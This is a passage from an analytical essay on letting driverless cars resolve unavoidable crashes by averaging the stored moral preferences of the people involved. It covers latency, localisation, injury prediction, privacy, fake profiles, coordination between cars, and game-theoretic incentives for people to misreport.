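| Wait for the next position reading, two tags in use | 3.3 s | 46 m |

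The system had fixed cameras and a powerful server nearby, so a moving car might do worse. Looking up a record would also require both a request and a reply. If each takes 39 milliseconds, a 5G lookup takes about 80 milliseconds, which fits within even the shortest limit in the first table but leaves little time for anything else.

Direct links between phones may be much slower. In a field test, *Light commodity devices for building vehicular ad hoc networks* (2025) found an average delay of 1,042 milliseconds between phones in vehicles 75 metres apart, and the phones lost contact beyond that distance. Larger messages arrived faster, so the link seems to have been erratic. A pedestrian in immediate danger would usually be closer than 75 metres, which should help.

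The size of the record is not a problem. A vector of 23 weights takes up 92 bytes at four bytes per weight, while the messages road users send to share sensor data are typically at least 200 bytes, according to *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters* (2026). The paper's system used flashing lights to send 288 bytes in under 100 milliseconds, although the receiver needed a clear view of the lights.

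Identifying people is much harder. A camera can show that somebody in a dark coat is in the road, and a radio signal can show that someone with a certain preference record is nearby, but the car has to work out whether they are the same person. Ordinary satellite positioning on a phone can be off by several metres, too much to tell a pedestrian in the road from one on the kerb. *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026) presents ultra-wideband radio, which measures distances precisely, as an alternative where satellite signals are weak.

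Fu and colleagues' tags use this kind of radio. With one tag, the average error was 8 centimetres and the position updated ten times a second. With two, the error rose to 22 centimetres and updates came only about every three seconds, because the equipment had to reconnect each time it switched between people. Better equipment could presumably fix that. Between updates, the system estimates positions as if people kept walking at the same speed, which is a poor assumption for somebody who has just stepped off the kerb. Vehicles could also block the signal, and nearby Wi-Fi could interfere with it.

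The car could try to recognise faces instead. But this would fail if a pedestrian was looking the other way, and it would require a database of nearly everybody's face that every car could search.

Predicting who is in danger is also hard. In a simulation with 232 virtual pedestrians, Fu and colleagues' software predicted 66 of 68 collisions, but also 45 that never happened. A warning system can tolerate false alarms, but in a preference scheme a false alarm could give a vote to somebody who was never at risk, and the car would have retrieved that person's private record for no reason.

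### What a car can work out beforehand

Once the car has the records, combining them requires little computation. Averaging ten vectors of 23 weights takes 207 additions and 23 divisions, and scoring three manoeuvres takes another 69 multiplications. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would finish in under a microsecond.

A car that uses the preferences of a national electorate doesn't have to search for the records of the people in a crash. The electorate is the same in every crash, so the system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* can average everybody's vectors offline and give every car the same summary. The people in a crash have no such summary because nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and a city of a million people contains more than 160,000 trillion possible groups of three, too many to summarize in advance. The car could average any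 one group's vectors instantly if it knew who was in the group.

A car could do much of the identification and retrieval before an emergency by loading its occupants' preferences when they get in and collecting those of pedestrians and cyclists as they come into range. In an emergency, it would then only have to select the people at risk and average their preferences. This would help less with a child who runs out from behind a parked van, because the car might have received a signal from the child's phone but could not have matched it to a person. The car would also have to collect preferences from everyone it passed, perhaps thousands of people a day, in case of a crash that will almost certainly never happen.

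### Predicting who would be hurt

For each manoeuvre, the car has to estimate how likely it is to hit each person and how badly it would hurt them. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. The software goes through the possible positions, directions and speeds of another road user, multiplies the severity of each resulting collision by its probability, and adds up the results.

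Many existing methods do this by drawing random samples, which takes a lot of computation. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and give each pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side collision can count differently from a front-to-front one. Their method is fast enough for planning a car's path in real time.

However, their example measures severity by the energy of the impact rather than by the injuries it causes. The method is also designed to overestimate the chance of a collision. This is sensible when the car is trying to keep its distance from everyone, but when it has to choose between two people, overestimating one person's risk more than the other's could bias the decision.

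One way to predict injuries is to estimate how much each vehicle's speed will suddenly change in the crash. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) explains that software can estimate this change beforehand from the conservation of momentum, then use published curves to find the probability of each level of injury. If a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide head-on at a combined speed of 60 km/h and stay locked together, the lighter car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the heavier car's by 20 km/h. So even this basic method requires the car to know how heavy the other vehicle is.

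The same change in speed can also injure two people very differently. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' prediction model accounts for seat belts, airbags and the occupant's characteristics. A car might sense these things about its own passengers, but it would need other cars to send the same information about theirs. The study simplified the problem by assuming that each car carried only a driver. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) calls predicting injuries in arbitrary crashes "highly complex" and considers only crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another.

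Data on pedestrians can be limited. Pickering and Burnham reproduce British figures from 108 crashes, in which 4% of the injuries were fatal at impact speeds of 30 to 40 km/h, 13% at 40 to 50, 11% at 50 to 60 and 50% above 60. Being hit at 55 km/h is surely not safer than being hit at 45, so the dip probably reflects the small sample. Pickering and Burnham also treat age as fixed, although they list it as one of three main influences on a pedestrian's injuries.

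A model trained on past crashes may learn patterns that don't help a car choose a manoeuvre. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which predicts injuries in automated-driving crashes, found that different factors were associated with different levels of severity. For example, being stopped or parked was associated with no injury, and driving in the afternoon with moderate or worse injuries. The time of day might help an insurer forecast claims, but it isn't a reason for a car to steer towards one person instead of another.

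These predictions also contain a hidden value judgement. To compare a pedestrian hit by the car with an occupant whose car hits a barrier, Pickering and Burnham put both on a five-level scale. Their formula assigns the levels weights of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person, so one person at level four counts as much as 16 people at level three. The programmer who chose those numbers could affect the result more than a pedestrian whose stored preference doubles the weight of harm outside the car.

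Even a perfect injury model would not be enough to predict the harm, because the car may not carry out the manoeuvre as planned. A car steering to hit a wall at an angle might skid and hit it head-on. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* includes this uncertainty in its estimates of harm.

### Phones, local averages and defaults

The simplest remedy for slow lookups is to have people's phones broadcast their preferences, so the car doesn't have to request them. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (2025) lists several problems with using phones for collision warnings, including battery drain and a crowded radio channel. Broadcasting preferences would probably cause both problems too. Some people will have no phone or a flat battery. If each person's record had an independent 80% chance of reaching the car, the car would receive all the records 51% of the time in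 a crash with three people and 11% of the time with ten.

The missing records would mostly belong to people outside the car. A taxi company can load its passengers' preferences when they book, but the car may never identify the pedestrians. In the earlier example, the occupant stored 0.7, each pedestrian stored 0.2, and the car swerved if the mean was below 0.4. With all three records, the mean is about 0.37 and the car swerves. If the car had only the occupant's record, the mean would be 0.7 and it would not swerve.

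| What the car uses for the pedestrians | Mean occupant weight | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Their own records | 0.37 | Swerve |
| Nothing, because it found no records | 0.70 | Straight |
| A local average of 0.45 | 0.53 | Straight |
| A default of 0.2 for people on foot | 0.37 | Swerve |

If the car left out the people it couldn't identify, the scheme would go back to being a personal setting for the passenger. A separate default for pedestrians would correct this bias if it matched the preferences most pedestrians store. The car would also need a default manoeuvre in case the records arrive too late. Braking in a straight line is the obvious choice, but in this example it endangers the pedestrians, so a slow connection would also favour the passenger.

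A local average is a more practical compromise. The car could download a district's average preference at the start of a trip and use it for anyone it couldn't identify. But the average would describe the people registered in the district, who may not be the people on its streets. Crossing a boundary could also change how a car treated the same pedestrian. If the car used the average for nearly everyone outside, it would in effect be combining preferences across a whole society, only at the scale of a district and with its own passengers added.

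### More crashes than a questionnaire can cover

No form could ask about every possible crash. The Moral Machine's 20 types of victim can form 53,129 groups of up to five, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs of groups to choose between. A preference vector partly solves this problem by generalising from a few answers, but those answers may not be enough to determine its weights.

*Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) caps the total size of each person's weights because there may otherwise be no best estimate of them. If a person's answers all follow one simple pattern, doubling every weight always fits the answers better, so the weights could grow without limit. For such a person, the cap determines how strong their preferences appear to be.

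Uncertain outcomes are easy to include in the calculation, but people who answered questions about certain deaths may not weigh risks in proportion to their size, as the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* showed.

Asking people for a single occupant weight demands less of the car, which then only has to distinguish the people inside it from those outside. It doesn't have to classify a hooded figure as a child or an adult within a tenth of a second. But a single weight is a cruder record of people's preferences and leaves out any views they have about children.

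### Two cars with different electorates

When two driverless cars are about to collide, the best manoeuvre for one depends on what the other does. In one of Wang, Zhou and colleagues' simulated crashes, emergency braking reduced the sudden change in a car's speed from 5.07 to 3.96 metres per second. Letting the software steer that car as well reduced it to 3.56. When the software controlled both cars, it turned the head-on crash into a side impact and reduced the change to 1.06.

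Cars have to exchange their plans to get this benefit. Without communication, the software assumed the other car would carry on as it was. As Dong and colleagues note, autonomous cars don't strictly need to communicate with other vehicles to drive themselves, so many may lack the equipment. Human drivers can't join a negotiation in the last second before a crash.

Stored preferences make coordination harder because each car may include different people's preferences. One car might detect a cyclist who is hidden from the other, giving it an extra vote and a different average. Both cars would need to use the same list of people, the same records and the same estimate of the risk to each person. They would also have to compare combinations of manoeuvres. With three options per car, there are nine combinations for two cars and 27 for three.

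The cars must also hold any lottery jointly. Suppose two cars approach head-on and will miss each other if both steer to their own right or both to their own left. If each chooses a side at random, they will collide half the time. A shared random number would prevent this if it reached both cars in time.

These problems are smaller under a mandatory setting. Cars could still estimate the risks differently, but they would all weigh harms the same way, and a simple convention such as "steer right" could settle some cases without the cars exchanging messages.

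### Checking a decision afterwards

After a fatal crash, the victim's family and the police will want to know why the car swerved. If the car logged the records, the risk estimates, the available manoeuvres and the aggregation rule, an investigator could repeat the calculation with a spreadsheet. That makes a weighted average much easier to audit than a neural network that chooses the manoeuvre directly.

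The inputs are harder to check. If the software gave a pedestrian a 30% chance of dying and she died, the estimate might still have been right. An auditor would need many similar crashes to see whether about 30% of the people with that estimate died, and such crashes are rare. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' injury model uses deep learning, so it may also be hard to explain why the model predicted 30% instead of 50%.

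Combining preferences also makes cars harder to test before they go on sale. A regulator can run a car with one mandatory setting through thousands of simulated crashes. If only the occupant weight varies, the regulator can still find the threshold at which the car changes its manoeuvre in each crash. With 23 varying weights there is no single threshold, and a rare combination could produce a manoeuvre that nobody had tested.

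A useful log would also reveal each person's stored preferences. The family could learn that their daughter died because a particular neighbour's preference tipped the average. Deleting the records would protect the neighbour but leave the family unable to check the decision.

### Keeping preferences private

Nadia might not want her employer, or the person she just stepped around on the pavement, to know whom she would let die. Wang, Liu and colleagues' system protects voters' preferences through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Changing one voter's answers can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

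If voters trust the organisation that collects their preferences, it can calculate the average and add random noise to each weight in the average. The typical size of the noise is 2B / (Nε), where N is the number of voters and B is the cap on the total size of each person's weights. If voters don't trust the organisation, they can each add noise before sending anything, but this makes the average much less accurate. A third method adds noise while the software is learning a voter's weights. It hides individual answers instead of the voter's whole record, and is more accurate than having voters add noise themselves.

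In a test with 200 Moral Machine voters, the system without privacy protection was 98.2% accurate. The first and third methods kept accuracy above 80% when ε was more than 0.3 and above 90% when it was more than 1.

These results don't apply to a crash, because the noise grows as the number of voters falls. The table uses Wang, Liu and colleagues' cap of B = 2, with ε = 1.

| Number of voters | Typical noise on each weight |
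|---|---|
| 1,303,778 | 0.000003 |
| 200 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.33 |

A cap of 2 spread over 23 features limits a person's weights to an average size of about 0.09. For three people, the noise would be about 15 times that, so the combined vector would be almost meaningless.

A single occupant weight doesn't solve the problem. One person's record can change the mean of three records by up to 1/3, so the noise at ε = 1 would have a typical size of 0.33. In the example with a mean of 0.37 and a threshold of 0.4, the noise would reverse the car's decision about 45% of the time.

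Encryption might let a car calculate an average without reading the individual records, but its manoeuvre could still reveal information about them. Suppose a car carrying one person swerves to avoid one pedestrian, and an accident report states that the car swerves when the average is below 0.4. If the occupant knows that she stored 0.5, she can work out that the pedestrian stored less than 0.3.

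### False and duplicate profiles

When the electorate is small, a few fake votes can also change the result. Suppose an occupant has stored 0.9 and the only pedestrian has stored 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.4 the car goes straight. If the pedestrian carries five phones that each broadcast 0.1 as a separate person, the mean falls to 0.23 and the car swerves. Using the median would not help, since most of the records would be the pedestrian's. Someone could also jam the signals and force the car to use its defaults.

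An authority could issue one digitally signed record to each person, and cars could reject unsigned records and copies. But a signature that never changed would let anyone with a receiver track its owner. Changing it every few minutes would make tracking harder, but each person would then have several valid signatures, and the car would need to recognize that they belonged to the same person without learning who that person was. It would have to do this for everyone in the few tenths of a second available, unless it had checked their signatures earlier.

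The car could also cap the number of records it counts at the number of people it can see. This would stop the man with five phones if he were alone, but not in a crowd of people without records. Neither check would catch someone who carries one genuine record but has exaggerated the preferences in it.

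## Why people who expect to ride or to walk would misreport

A pedestrian who believes that all lives count equally might still store an occupant weight of 0 for her own safety. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* gives some reason to expect this, because its participants didn't want for themselves the cars they judged most moral. They had nothing to gain by misreporting their survey answers, whereas a stored preference could save the life of the person who stores it.

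### The safest report for riders and walkers

In the crash with one occupant and two pedestrians, going straight gives each pedestrian a 0.3 chance of dying, and swerving gives the occupant a 0.9 chance. Consider a person who expects to be the occupant in a share d of the crashes of this kind that she is involved in, and one of the pedestrians in the rest. If the car swerves with probability s, her own risk of dying in such a crash is

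d × 0.9 × s + (1 - d) × 0.3 × (1 - s).

The first part is her risk as an occupant, who is in danger only if the car swerves. The second is her risk as a pedestrian, who is in danger only if it goes straight. Her risk is 0.3 × (1 - d) if the car always goes straight and 0.9 × d if it always swerves. These risks are equal at d = 0.25.

| Share of crashes as the occupant (d) | Risk if the car goes straight | Risk if it swerves | Safest report |
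|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | w = 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | w = 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 | Makes no difference |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | w = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | w = 1 |

Her risk is linear in s, so no intermediate value of s can be safer than both extremes. Under the mean rule, storing a higher occupant weight can only make the car less likely to swerve. Her safest report is therefore 1 if d is above 0.25 and 0 if it is below, whatever she believes is right and whatever other people have stored. When d is near 0.25, a small change in her travel habits could move her safest report from one extreme to the other, although she has little at stake there. At d = 0.26, her risk differs by only about one percentage point between the two manoeuvres.

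The tipping point is the pedestrian's risk divided by the sum of the two risks, 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. It is below one half because the occupant's risk in this crash is greater than the pedestrian's. A person who is on foot in two thirds of her crashes would therefore still be safer if the car protected its occupant.

That person is also the average participant, because one in three people in these crashes is an occupant. With d = 1/3, her risk is 0.2 if the car goes straight and 0.3 if it swerves, so self-interest leads her to prefer going straight, which also has fewer expected deaths. Self-interest does no harm here as long as people could easily be in any of the three positions. It distorts the result when they know which position they are likely to be in, like a retired man who never takes taxis or an executive who rarely walks anywhere.

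The calculation so far covers a single crash with fixed odds. Over many crashes with different odds, the same person would want the car to swerve in some and go straight in others. Suppose the occupant's risk is a if the car swerves, and each pedestrian's risk is b if it goes straight. She is safer if the car swerves when d × a is less than (1 - d) × b, and the car does swerve when w × a is less than (1 - w) × 2b. These two conditions match in every crash if the combined weight, w, is 2d / (1 + d). Somebody with d = 1/3 would therefore want a combined weight of 0.5, and somebody with d = 0.5 would want 0.67.

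Under the mean rule, she should usually store a more extreme number than the one she wants the car to use, because other people's records pull the average away from it. If she wants 0.67 and the other two people have each stored 0.5, she has to store 3 × 0.67 - 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes a general result about such averages. If everyone wants a different outcome and chooses their best report given everyone else's, at most one person reports anything other than the top or bottom of the scale, and that person gets exactly the outcome they want.

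### A single record or one for each role

The form might ask people for one number, or let them give separate numbers for when they ride and when they walk. Separate numbers are more informative when people answer sincerely, but they make exaggeration much more effective.

Suppose Nadia, the commuter who takes taxis to work and walks everywhere else, is the occupant in half of her crashes, and everybody else has stored 0.5. If she can store only one number, her best choice is 1. The car then always goes straight, and her average risk is 0.15. If she could store a separate number for each role, she would store 1 as an occupant and 0 as a pedestrian. The mean would be 0.67 when she is in the car, so the car would go straight, and 0.33 when she is on foot, so the car would swerve. Her risk would fall to zero, and other people would bear all of it.

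This works only while the others are honest. The table shows what happens if everybody reports for their own safety and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three positions.

| Type of record | Occupant stores | Each pedestrian stores | Mean | Manoeuvre | Each person's average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for all roles | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Straight | 0.2 |
| Separate numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Swerve | 0.3 |

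Switching to separate numbers for riding and walking can never make a person less safe if the others don't change their records, so everyone has some reason to switch. But if everyone switches, everyone is at greater risk than before, much as in the prisoner's dilemma of personal settings. Requiring a single number protects people because they must choose it without knowing whether they will be riding or walking in a crash.

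A rule that allows only one number would be hard to enforce if people could change their number at any time. A phone app could raise Nadia's weight to 1 when she gets into a taxi and lower it to 0 when she gets out. The rule therefore conflicts with the earlier suggestion that records should be easy to revise. It also makes no difference to people who always ride or always walk, because they already know which side of a crash they would be on.

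### How the car ends up swerving against everyone's judgement

Suppose all three people in the crash believe that every life counts equally, and they all store 0.5. The car goes straight because the mean is above the threshold of 0.4. The table shows what happens if they then change their records one at a time to protect themselves.

| Change | Occupant | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Mean | Manoeuvre |
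|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Straight |
| First pedestrian switches to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Swerve |
| Occupant switches to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Straight |
| Second pedestrian switches to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Swerve |

Milder exaggeration would have been enough at each step. The first pedestrian needed to store a value below 0.2, the occupant one above 0.7, and the second pedestrian one below 0.2. But nobody can be sure what the others have stored, so it is safer to exaggerate as much as possible.

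After the last change, the occupant cannot respond with a higher number, because the scale stops at 1. The pedestrians are safe, so they have no reason to change their answers. The car swerves, which causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 0.6, even though all three people think it should go straight.

People might make these changes over months or years as they hear how cars have behaved, or a cautious person might work them out alone before filling in the form. Nobody could make them during the crash. A pedestrian who suspects that occupants will store 1 has a reason to store 0, even if she would have preferred an honest vote. So believing that others exaggerate could be enough to start the process.

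### Why the numbers on each side count twice

When everyone exaggerates fully, each occupant stores an occupant weight of 1 and each pedestrian stores 0. The mean weight is then the fraction of people in the crash who are occupants, which is o / (o + p) for o occupants and p pedestrians.

The weighted loss from swerving is o / (o + p) × o × 0.9, and the weighted loss from going straight is p / (o + p) × p × 0.3. Both are divided by o + p, so the car swerves when

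o² × 0.9 < p² × 0.3.

A car that counted all lives equally would swerve when o × 0.9 is less than p × 0.3, that is, when there are more than three pedestrians for each occupant. With full exaggeration, the threshold falls to the square root of 3, or about 1.73 pedestrians per occupant.

| Occupants | Pedestrians | Expected deaths if straight | Expected deaths if swerving | Manoeuvre with equal weights | Manoeuvre with full exaggeration |
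|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Straight | Straight |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Straight | Swerve |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Straight | Straight |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Straight | Swerve |

Exaggeration therefore makes the double counting much worse for the driverless bus with 40 passengers and one cyclist ahead. With equal weights, the bus would swerve to avoid a 0.9 chance of killing the cyclist as long as each passenger's risk of dying was below about 1 in 44. If everybody exaggerated, that risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,800. The distortion favours whichever side has more people, so it would favour a group of pedestrians over the only passenger in a taxi.

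Full exaggeration also makes the records worthless, because they then show only which side each person is on, not how that person would weigh one life against another. The car could reach the same decision by counting the people on each side, without matching anyone to a record.

### When two groups disagree about values

People might also misreport because they want their own moral view to win, regardless of who gets hurt. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton studied this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, which examines how *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* averages preference vectors.

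The model has two groups, a majority and a minority. The members of each group share one true preference vector, and all vectors have the same length, so nobody gains influence by storing larger numbers. The system averages the vectors, weighting each group by its share of the population, and uses the average to choose one outcome from each pair.

Only the direction of a vector affects how it ranks outcomes, so the angle between two vectors measures how much they disagree. Feffer and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are equally spread in all directions, the share of pairs of outcomes that two vectors rank differently is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so two people whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of the pairs. Each group's payoff is the share of decisions that match its true preferences, so its payoff rises as the angle between its true vector and the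 average shrinks.

The table shows the model's results for minorities of 40% and 30% when everyone reports truthfully. It counts only disputes, the pairs that the two groups would decide differently.

| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs in dispute | Disputes a 40% minority wins | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 40% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 13% |
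| 170° | 94% | 11% | 4% |

A minority always wins less than its share of disputes, although the shortfall is too small to see in the first row. The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart, so a minority has the least influence when it disagrees most. A minority's vector turns the average towards its own view if it is at right angles to the majority's, but if the two are nearly opposite, it mostly shortens the average, which doesn't affect any decision.

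### How a majority can cancel the minority's vote

The majority can do even better by misreporting. Suppose 60% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 40% care only about sparing pedestrians. With one weight for each concern, the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1). If everyone reports truthfully, the average is (0.6, 0.4), and the minority wins about 37% of disputes.

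The majority could instead report (0.75, -0.67), pretending to want cars to hit pedestrians in order to cancel out the minority's concern for them. The weight on sparing pedestrians then averages 0.6 × -0.67 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0, so the averaged preferences depend only on the number of lives saved, and the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports, so the majority wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, each group settles on one report instead of choosing at random, and neither group can do better by changing only its own report.

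If the minority is a share α of the population, its best reply can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most the angle whose sine is α / (1 - α). For a 40% minority, the sine is 0.4 / 0.6 and the angle is about 42 degrees. In equilibrium, the majority overshoots its true view by exactly that angle in the opposite direction, so the minority's reply turns the average back to the majority's true view.

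The two reports end up about 132 degrees apart, even if the true views are only 30 degrees apart. Anyone inspecting the records would think the population was much more divided than it is.

When the groups' preferences are almost opposed, the groups may never settle on what to report. For a 40% minority, no pure equilibrium exists if the angle between the true vectors is about 138 degrees or more. At 150 degrees, for example, the majority would have to overshoot by 42 degrees. Its reported vector would then be 192 degrees from the minority's true vector in one direction and 168 degrees in the other, so the minority could do better by pulling the average the shorter way. The majority would then have to overshoot on the other side, and the minority would switch back.

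People with ordinary preferences can disagree this much. The woman and man in the earlier example, who both wanted fewer deaths but had weights of +3 and -3 on pedestrians as victims, differ by about 143 degrees. If 60% of people were like one of them and 40% like the other, the averages could keep shifting as each group responded to the other. This is less likely with a smaller minority, because the limit rises to about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and 174 degrees for one of 10%.

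### A single occupant weight gives the minority more protection

The majority's strategy works only if its members can report a vector in any direction. A scale from 0 to 1 limits how far anyone can exaggerate their preferences.

Suppose 60% of a national electorate want a combined occupant weight of 0.3 and 40% want 0.9. The minority would store 1. The majority would need to store a negative number to bring the mean down to 0.3, but the lowest weight it can store is 0, so the mean is 0.4. In a straight vote between the two weights, the majority would get 0.3. If the majority wanted 0.5 instead, it could get that mean by storing about 0.17.

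Renault and Trannoy (2003) studied averages of this kind in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. They found that strategic voting leads to a unique outcome, which under some conditions is closer to what the minority wants than the result of majority voting. This doesn't contradict Feffer and colleagues, whose voters choose directions instead of points on a bounded scale. But it suggests that the simple one-number form has an advantage over a preference vector, apart from how quickly people can fill it in.

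However, this protection hardly takes into account what the minority wants. In the first example, the minority would get 0.4 whether it wanted 0.5 or 0.9, because the outcome depends almost entirely on the minority's size and on whether its members want a higher or lower value than the result.

### What the two-group model leaves out

Feffer and colleagues give every member of a group the same preferences to make the effect of averaging easier to see. They don't claim that real groups are this uniform, and they say the problems would remain if opinions varied within each group. That seems right for truthful reports, because opposed vectors cancel out however many there are. The claim that the majority wins every dispute is less robust, because a population of many small groups may have no stable majority, and someone in the majority on one issue may be in the minority on another.

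The model also assumes that possible outcomes are spread equally in all directions, but in real crashes they aren't. Nearly all crashes involve few people, and some combinations of features hardly ever occur. A minority whose concern comes up often could therefore lose a higher or lower percentage of the disputes that matter to it than the table shows.

Voters in the model can report any vector. The 2017 voting system instead infers vectors from people's choices between crashes, so a voter could exaggerate only by answering as if she held a different view. She could easily do this by choosing to save the pedestrians every time, but exaggerating by the precise amount that the majority needs would be much harder. A crude rule like this could also benefit her more than the model implies, because the system gives consistent voters more influence.

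Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals would arrive at the same reports without conspiring, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Members of a group all want the same thing, so anything that maximises the group's payoff also maximises each member's. The argument's weak point is motivation, because one person out of a million has almost no effect on the average, and even a slight reluctance to lie could outweigh the benefit. In his plain-language summary of the paper, Feffer lists the assumption that people are rational actors among those that need further investigation.

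The knowledge requirement is a bigger obstacle when only the people in the crash can vote. A national authority could publish the average vector, and a determined majority could respond to it. But nobody can know the average of the three people who will be in a future crash, or calculate how far to overshoot. In the running example, though, an occupant who only wants to survive can exaggerate by storing 1, and a pedestrian with the same aim can store 0, without knowing who else will be there.

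### Whether crashes are too rare for anyone to bother

One objection is that hardly anyone will bother to misreport, because hardly anyone will ever be in an unavoidable collision. The benefit of misreporting is certainly small. Suppose again that Nadia has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in such a crash, and would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. If her record always decided the outcome, exaggerating would be worth at most $9 a year to her as an occupant, because it could spare her a 0.9 chance of dying in the crash, and at most $3 as a pedestrian. Her record often wouldn't decide the outcome, so the real value would be lower.

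But once Nadia is filling in the form, exaggerating by storing 0 takes no longer than storing 0.5, and the record could last for years. A gain of a dollar or two is enough to make misreporting worthwhile for someone indifferent to honesty.

The objection is stronger if it is based on conscience. Many people would feel uncomfortable lying about a question of life and death, and because crashes are rare, they would give up very little by telling the truth. If Nadia would pay more than a few dollars to avoid that discomfort, she will report honestly. The surcharge discussed earlier would have a similar effect on people who want a high occupant weight, but an insurer has no obvious way to charge a pedestrian for storing 0.

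The objection from rarity is strongest in a national electorate. If the combined weight were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, changing one record by 0.5 in an electorate of 1.3 million would alter the car's decision in roughly one crash in 2.6 million. The benefit to Nadia would be a few millionths of a dollar a year. The objection is much weaker among the three people in a crash, because each record counts for far more.

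People could misreport by following an organisation's advice. A motoring association could advise its members to store 1, and a walkers' group could recommend 0, so only one person at each organisation would have to work out the best report. App designers could make misreporting even easier with a button labelled "maximum protection".

The rarity of these crashes could also affect who answers. If most people think the form is a waste of time, many of those who do fill it in may have unusually strong views or have been through a frightening experience. A much-publicised crash might also prompt more people to answer in ways that protect themselves than the risk would justify. I don't think anyone can say in advance whether apathy would make the stored preferences more or less honest.

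### Experiments on strategic voting

None of the experiments discussed here tests whether people would misreport crash preferences to protect their own lives, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. The best available evidence comes from laboratory games in which people vote with money at stake.

In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) tested a game very similar to choosing an occupant weight. They assigned each of 168 students in Milan a position between 0 and 20. Groups of 21 students then voted for numbers on the same scale, and the outcome was the average vote. Each student earned more the closer the outcome was to their own position. In equilibrium, everyone with a position below 10 votes 0 and everyone above 10 votes 20.

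In the version where students knew how positions were distributed, 44.4% of votes were at exactly the predicted extreme. Only 8.9% matched the voter's own position. The remaining votes followed neither strategy exactly. Some were partial exaggerations, and others were hard to explain, such as votes for the opposite extreme. (These percentages leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic votes would have been the same.)

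Students with positions close to the ends of the scale exaggerated most often, choosing the extreme 58% of the time, compared with 44% for those with moderate positions and 23% for those near the centre. In the crash scheme, that would make people who always ride or always walk the most likely to exaggerate, and they also gain the most from exaggerating.

Students also voted more strategically as they gained experience. In the first five rounds, when they received no information about results, only about a quarter of their votes were fully strategic. In the version without information about positions, the proportion rose from 30% to 51% within the first five rounds of feedback. Students who had taken a game theory course were more likely to exaggerate.

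A person storing a crash preference would be more like a student in the first five rounds, because almost nobody would see the effect of their own record. This is the best evidence that exaggeration would be limited. But the experiment used neutral language and gave students no advice. A newspaper article explaining the safest answer could teach people as much as many rounds of experience.

The students also seemed to find it harder to exaggerate when their position kept changing. Among those without information about positions, strategic voting fell at first when they moved to a new position after five rounds in the same one. Nadia, who changes roles twice a day, might similarly fail to notice which answer suits her, unless an app worked it out for her.

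Puppe and Rollmann tested a harder problem, in which groups of five people divided 100 units of money between three projects. This task is closer to choosing a preference vector because people chose several numbers at once. Under the mean rule, none of the 288 group outcomes matched the result that honest votes would have produced. Participants tended to vote for an extreme when they could easily see which extreme would help them.

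But only 2.8% of the outcomes matched the equilibrium that the researchers had singled out as the most obvious. Many people may still have voted strategically, since one person's mistake can change a group's result, but the low figure suggests that many would exaggerate a complicated preference vector clumsily. That could do harm. In 30% of the outcomes, another division of the money would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a crash, clumsy exaggerations could leave the car with priorities that none of the people involved wanted.

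Puppe and Rollmann also cast doubt on the idea that people tell the truth whenever lying doesn't benefit them. Under the other rule they tested, a version of the median, many participants who had no influence on the result still misreported their preferences. But nothing in the game made honesty feel like a duty, and people might feel that duty when asked whose life a car should save.

Evidence from a different voting rule is more encouraging. *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) studied participants who voted by Borda count. Surprisingly few tried to manipulate the result, even when they knew more than others about everybody's preferences. Manipulation became significantly more common when they could also see how others had voted. The low rates may not carry over to the scheme for cars, because the best false ranking in a Borda election depends on how others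 vote, whereas someone facing a mean of occupant weights only has to know which direction to push it. The effect of seeing other people's votes is still a reason to keep records private.

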